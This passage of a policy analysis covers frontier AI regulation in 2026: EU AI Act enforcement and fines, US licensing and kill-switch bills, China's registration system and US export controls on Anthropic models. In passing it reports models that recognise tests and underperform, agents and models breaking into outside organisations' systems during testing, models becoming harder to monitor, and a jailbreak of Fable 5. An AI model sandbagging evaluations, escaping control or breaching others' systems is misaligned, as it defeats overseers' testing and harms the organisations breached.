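The exception for similarly safe models is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the comparison between models depends partly on benchmark performance. A model that sets a new record for hacking should therefore not qualify for the exception on cyberattack risk, though it might on biological weapons risk. The exception mostly helps companies that release minor updates or trail the leaders. But it relies on the developer's own measurements, and a model that recognises a test and underperforms could look safer than it is.

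The exception for a failed search is harder to defend. Few organisations have the expertise and security to do this work, and the developer runs the search. A company could offer low fees or awkward terms and end up without an evaluator, without clearly breaking a rule. A good evaluator also needs extensive access, which gives a secretive company a reason to hope that nobody suitable applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The first draft of the Code had named the AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. If the Code had kept that as a fallback, the AI Office could have tested the model after a failed search, whereas now the developer only has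 to write about the uncertainty.

Even without the exceptions, this would not quite be a mandatory audit, because a company can opt out by not signing the code, and the evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities rather than check whether the company has followed its framework.

### Who signed, and what refusing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, along with several smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August.

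A developer that refuses to sign the Code still has all its duties under the Act. Under Article 55, a company that does not adhere to the Code or a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signing is not a complete defence, because only compliance with a European harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the company has met its obligations. Signatories do get a fairly clear account of what the regulator expects, and some credit if they break the rules, since the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

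Meta's current scaling policy covers three of the Code's four risks but has no threshold for manipulation. A signatory could not leave that risk out. Meta, which has not signed the Code, would have to persuade the Commission that it manages the risk some other way or that its models do not pose it.

Mistral signed the Code but, as of June 2026, had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. Outsiders cannot tell whether it gave one to the AI Office in confidence, which would satisfy the Code but not the Seoul promise.

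### The AI Office's powers and the maximum fine

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers.

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
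| Information requests (Article 91) | Demanding documents and answers from a developer |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Testing a model, directly or through independent experts, when the documents do not settle whether the developer complies or when a systemic risk needs investigation |
| Measures (Article 93) | Requiring a developer to comply, to mitigate a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
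| Fines (Article 101) | Penalising a breach of the rules, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access, or a failure to carry out a required measure |

A fine requires that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the limit as

maximum fine = the larger of 3% × worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

The €15 million and 3% limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a small company with a frontier model could be fined more than 3% of its turnover. Turnover is measured for the whole corporate group in the previous financial year. The developer has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

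OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. On that basis the most it could have to pay is

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million,

more than thirty times the most that California could seek over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. A decision in 2027 would use OpenAI's revenue for 2026, which is likely to be a good deal higher.

For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine of 3% is about eleven days' revenue (0.03 × 365 ≈ 10.95). In the earlier example, a month's delay costs a developer a tenth of that month's revenue, or about three days' worth. By the compliance formula from the first section, and ignoring damage to its reputation, the developer does better to comply if the chance of a maximum fine is above 3 ÷ 10.95, or about 27%, which a competent regulator could achieve. But if the delay costs more than eleven days' revenue, the developer loses less by paying the fine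 than by complying, even if the fine is certain.

A recall could cost a developer more than the maximum fine, which equals about 10.95 days of its total revenue. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all from one model, keeping that model off the market would cost as much as the fine after about 55 days (10.95 ÷ 0.2). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, in German). But a recall would also deprive European customers of a product they rely on, and officials worried about complaints may be slow to order one.

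### The first four months

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The questions covered safety, security and copyright. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

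According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU under the Act that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. California found that the same hack did not meet its own reporting threshold. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models broke into three outside organisations during testing. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about these incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder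 to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings may follow in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So in four months the Office has repeatedly used its mildest power, and there is no public sign that it has fined anyone or forced a change to a model.

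A gap in the Act may be part of the reason. The Act does not apply to models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*), and both sets of break-ins happened during internal tests. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*; Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares notes that Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies.

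The Commission has some decent replies. The duty to mitigate systemic risk explicitly includes risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. One of the OpenAI models involved was Sol, which Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls a flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI could hardly claim that it was not yet on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But a model that has never left the laboratory, and that its developer is only testing, probably falls outside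 the Act. This gap is serious because the most capable models spend their first months in the laboratory.

The EU has amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission proposed it after consultations in 2025 showed that companies and authorities were not ready for parts of the law. The main delay is to the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Certain users of these systems, for example, will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. The package did not postpone the duties for frontier models or the start of the AI Office's powers, but it may still reflect how much political appetite there is for strict enforcement.

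Staffing is the more immediate limit. Stan reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, roughly one for each company that received a request. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), a New York Times investigation put the AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that it was still acquiring the technical knowledge it needs. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. In the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), AI Founders expects the Office to act mostly on complaints until then. Criticism has also come from Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, who said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

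### Company standards and a public enforcer

The argument for the European design is that it combines the flexibility of frameworks written by developers with government enforcement. Developers know their models best and can revise a framework as the science changes, while a legislature cannot rewrite a law every few months. If a framework is too weak, the AI Office can say so, test the model and order changes. Anthropic could rewrite the framework it keeps for the EU, as it rewrote its voluntary policy, but the Commission would be entitled to ask whether the new version still mitigated the risk.

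Meta's complaint about the burden is hard to accept for the largest companies, which already run most of these tests and write most of these reports, at a small cost compared with training a frontier model. The complaint is stronger for companies whose models are just above 10²⁵ FLOP. As more models cross that threshold, many will be far from the frontier but will still take up the time of a very small regulator. Raising the threshold would help both these companies and the regulator, provided the Commission used its power to designate dangerous models below it.

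Martino Lena (2026) takes the objection that companies write their own standards further. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing obliges them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but the regulator would still need grounds for rejecting a lax choice. The Act provides those grounds only in general terms, and a developer with good lawyers will argue that its own idea of acceptable risk is as reasonable as the Commission's.

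In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Either measure would probably improve enforcement more than a higher fine, because the fine is already large enough to matter, but the chance that 36 people will find and prove a breach the developer has not reported is low.

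## Licensing by statute: American proposals and China's registration system

A licensing law would keep an AI model off the market until an official approved it, whereas the European Commission can remove a dangerous model only after finding the danger. The United States has no licensing law for AI, although prominent people asked for one in 2023 and members of Congress have since introduced bills that would create parts of such a system. China has required public AI services to pass a government check since August 2023.

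### The case for licensing

The most careful argument for licensing is still the one Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023, partly on the grounds that a release is hard to undo. Under their proposal, a developer would get and keep a release licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards. To develop a model at all, it might need good security against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run.

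American law already controls some biological research at the development stage. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, even if they never sell anything.

For the test itself, the paper sketches how a risk assessment could decide what happens to a model:

- If severe risks are very unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, the developer can release it without extra restrictions.
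- If the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves considerable uncertainty, the developer limits who can have the weights and watches for trouble, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer releases the model with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If the developer cannot confidently reduce a severe risk, it does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

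Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing the models of 2023 could be out of proportion to the risk. Licensing seems easier to justify now that OpenAI has been unable to rule out critical hacking ability in one of its models.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence if the company broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, also called for licensing that year, partly to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and ability.

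Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri), who led the hearing, published a framework for legislation that September. An independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit the company.

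Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing companies, whereas a drug regulator approves each product. Licensing the company makes it easier to control training and internal use, and a trusted company does not have to wait for a decision on each new model. But it might then release a dangerous model that no official had examined. Anderljung and colleagues left both options open. A sensible system would probably license companies to train frontier models and require separate approval to release the few models that were much more capable than anything already on sale.

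### The federal bills of 2025 and 2026

None of the main bills introduced since then would create a full licence. Several have similar names or contents, and journalists sometimes describe them in nearly the same words.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Central requirement | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Take part in government testing | Sent to a Senate committee, 29 September 2025 |
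| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte and Trahan | Follow a safety framework and pay for outside audits | Sent to two House committees, 23 July 2026 |
| House kill switch bill | Lieu and Moran | Be able to shut a model down, and do so when ordered | Introduced, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | Build in a shutdown mechanism | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner and Schatz | Give a federal board 45 days' access before release | Blocked in the Senate, 29 September 2026 |

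#### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal retreated from their own framework in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to secret work. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

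This resembles a licence, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse permission. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it had found, and a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had done badly on every test. The bill leaves licensing requirements to a permanent system, which the department would have to recommend to Congress within 360 days. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

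Collecting evidence first is defensible while the tests are so immature. But the definitions would need work before anyone based a licence on them. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software bugs.

The bill has not advanced since the day it was introduced, according to the tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that a year later its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one. Sen. Blackburn's office has published a much broader bill that also contains sections on an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and on the obligation to participate, under the same headings as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

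#### Licensing the auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the organisations that check developers, but not the developers or their models. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the bill is a stand-alone version of one part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That draft already contained published frameworks and government-licensed verifiers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains, so the two texts overlap heavily.

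The duties increase with the developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the tiers, which are based on revenue and spending over the preceding three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model; reports of critical incidents |
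| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; yearly independent audit of whether the developer follows it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

California's law exempts start-ups that have raised billions but earn little, and the spending test closes most of that gap. Revenue of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of California's threshold. A laboratory with no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and the audit.

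A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with a framework that promised very little. The Under Secretary would also license verifiers, after finding that each was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a good rule because an auditor paid by its clients otherwise has little reason to report problems to them.

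Verifiers would apply a weaker standard, under which a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite posing a risk that most people would find alarming, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

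This is close to the opposite of a licence, because the model goes on sale if officials are understaffed, unsure or late, whereas a licensing requirement would keep it in the laboratory. However, the emergency power covers internal use, which a release licence would not. The bill also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if it causes no injury, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

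In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. The summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets and includes no time limit. The bill would also stop every other federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which could limit improvised measures such as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

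LegiScan's *US HB9925* records no action on the bill after 23 July, when the House referred it to committees. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

#### Two kill switch bills and an objection

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown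 order. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies and models the law covered.

Even $20 million a day could be too little. It equals the daily revenue of a company that earns

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $36 million a day. If one model brought in most of that, the company would lose less money by ignoring the order than by obeying it, at least until a court intervened or its customers left. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prosecution addresses that problem better than a larger fine would.

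The AI Emergency Button Act is a separate Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate act without a vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026).

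Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure on 29 September 2026 with a bill that did not yet have a number. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Some accounts describe this as a bill for mandatory safety reviews. It is separate from the bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced exactly a year earlier.

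According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said a federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. Cruz said he was still working on his own catastrophic risk bill with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But that same morning, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled.

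The Senate never voted on Warner's bill, so neither his request nor the one objection to it shows whether a majority supported the bill. Forty-five days would give officials time to find a problem, but whether they could stop the release would depend on the scope of the board's standards. If the standards covered dangerous abilities and a model had to meet them before release, the board would be running something very like a licensing system.

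Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence. A House bill of 25 June would do less, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In September, Hawley argued on national security grounds for mandatory testing before release, and he plans a bill on liability.

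Congress was slow even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for restraint. Warner explained the delay to the Associated Press by saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any of these bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

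### Would a licence work?

The oldest objection to licensing is that large companies want it because it would keep out competitors. Altman's enthusiasm for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI led the industry, strengthened that suspicion. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies for smaller firms. A high compute threshold also weakens the objection, because any company that can pay for such a large training run can also pay for a licence application. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would take ten thousand A100 chips about a year.

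Capture can also happen inside the regulator, if officials depend on the companies for information and hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues recommend consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials between roles and making them wait before joining a company they have regulated. These standard remedies help somewhat, but they do less about the severe shortage of expertise. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect, and a licensing office would need enough staff to decide every application on time. The FRONTIER Act would hand much of the work to private verifiers, but the government would still need people who can judge the quality of those verifiers.

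Unreliable tests are a more serious problem, because licensing decisions depend on their results. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The table compares a test that catches 80% of dangerous models with one that catches only 20%, perhaps because the models recognise the test and underperform. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 20% |
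|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models licensed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe models refused | 95 | 95 |
| Share of licensed models that are dangerous | 10 ÷ 865 ≈ 1.2% | 40 ÷ 895 ≈ 4.5% |

Without licensing, 5% of the models on sale would be dangerous. Licensing based on the better test cuts that share by three quarters. With the worse test, licensing hardly changes the share, still blocks 95 safe models, and gives the public false assurance about the models it approves. Supporters of licensing can reply that a developer deciding alone would rely on the same tests and have more reason to interpret the results in its own favour. They can also point to conditional licences, which let a regulator restrict access to a model and monitor it when its safety is in doubt. Both replies are good, but they support licensing only where the tests are at least moderately informative.

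The timing of the licensing decision matters more for open-weight models, because withdrawing a licence does not recall files people have already downloaded. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sensibly treats publishing a model's weights as releasing it. But a developer abroad could ignore the American licensing requirement and post its weights, and a law that bound only American companies might then push users towards less careful companies abroad. Licensing would still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities for as long as the companies it covered were ahead.

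### Constitutional limits

An American licensing law would also have to survive court challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It draws on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, in which a programmer challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. The district court treated software as speech. According to the paper, the appeal judges declined to extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. Weights look more like object code, but the case is not binding precedent.

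Even if weights are speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an administrative prior restraint, which courts permit with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt review by a judge. The strongest form of licensing fits these safeguards poorly, because the developer has to prove safety and the regulator has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fit better, because they expire and the Secretary has to justify them. A plan to classify AI research as secret would face a much harder test, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

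The law on open weights is less settled. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a "narrow path" for federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings.

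Under the major questions doctrine, US courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would therefore need a new statute. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the first set of rules, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within about two months of each other. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the basic duties into the statute and leaving the agency to update only the technical tests.

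### China's registration system

China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a light registration requirement turned into licensing as officials withheld approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel works for a free-market think tank and was arguing against American review of models before release, but the paper's description of the system in practice is broadly right.

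A company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and that office passes the application to the national office. The company tests its own model and submits the results, along with its test questions, its rules for labelling training data and a list of blocked words. Officials can then test the service themselves.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks to test for and required a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. The 5% limit meant a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

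Most of this concerns content. The first group of risks is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion. The others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. None of the pass marks depends on whether a model can help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

The regulator reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or between four and five a week. Waiting times are harder to establish. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Part of that delay occurred because the rules were not ready. Companies that build a product on a model someone else has already registered can use a simpler local procedure.

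The rules exempt research and any service that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without this approval. The rules do not cover the stage at which the American break-ins of 2026 began, and the EU's Act has a similar gap.

China's experience shows that a government can run an approval system for AI without stifling the industry. The regulator handled hundreds of applications, and DeepSeek and Alibaba became leading developers under its supervision. But its task was easier than an American safety regulator's would be, because an official can judge a political answer by reading it, while a model's hacking ability may stay hidden during testing. Approval also has not led DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish thresholds for catastrophic risk.

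Loesel's main worry is that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand political concessions. Conditions on cyberweapons could later expand to cover what a model says about federal policy. China's system supports this worry, although China had extensive censorship long before it had chatbots, and American courts would be much more hostile to conditions on opinions than to conditions on dangerous abilities. Officials can also exert pressure by not answering an application. Congress could prevent that by making approval automatic after a deadline, but then an understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through whenever it fell behind.

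## The United States in 2026: government approval without a licensing law

Congress has passed none of these bills, but since June 2026 the Trump administration has strongly influenced when the most capable American models go on sale. It has used export controls, private requests and a review process it calls voluntary. Together these amount to a de facto licence. No law requires developers to get permission, but they wait for it because the government has already blocked a company that went ahead.

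### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave only selected users access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the administration's change of course to that announcement. Officials then argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory a testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, feared that the biggest companies would capture the regulator under a licensing system, and he got a voluntary programme.

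President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
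2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

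The review also covers only one kind of danger, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen would not be reviewed. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

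The order includes a disclaimer, which the White House has cited ever since, that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This means only that the section creates no licensing power. It does not remove powers that officials already had, such as the Commerce Department's authority over exports, and a later section expressly preserves the authority that the law gives to each department.

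### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

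At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried.

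The ban took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by late that night it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter was formally about foreigners, but it took away a product that the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

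### How an export control reaches a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates what American companies may export, usually through a public list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to that list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

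Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because the restriction applied to every foreigner in the world.

The ban applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot fits the definition, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service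 outside its rules. The regulation Lutnick cited was also an odd choice, because it concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes Russia and China.

The department could answer by pointing to distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, then access to the model is a little like access to the technology inside it. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay's conclusion that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain" seems right.

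A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied, then spent two and a half weeks negotiating. Negotiating was probably quicker than suing, even if the law was on Anthropic's side, because a court could easily have taken longer to decide.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. The letter that took the models off the market was therefore subject to fewer checks than a decision to restore a single customer's access.

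### The risk and the repair

An administration official gave the government's reasons on the day of the letter, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said that another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not paused the release when the administration asked it to. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems against attack.

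The other company was Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap models.

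If this is accurate, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and the letter was an overreaction to that finding. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and nobody has published Amazon's report. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the concern seriously. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

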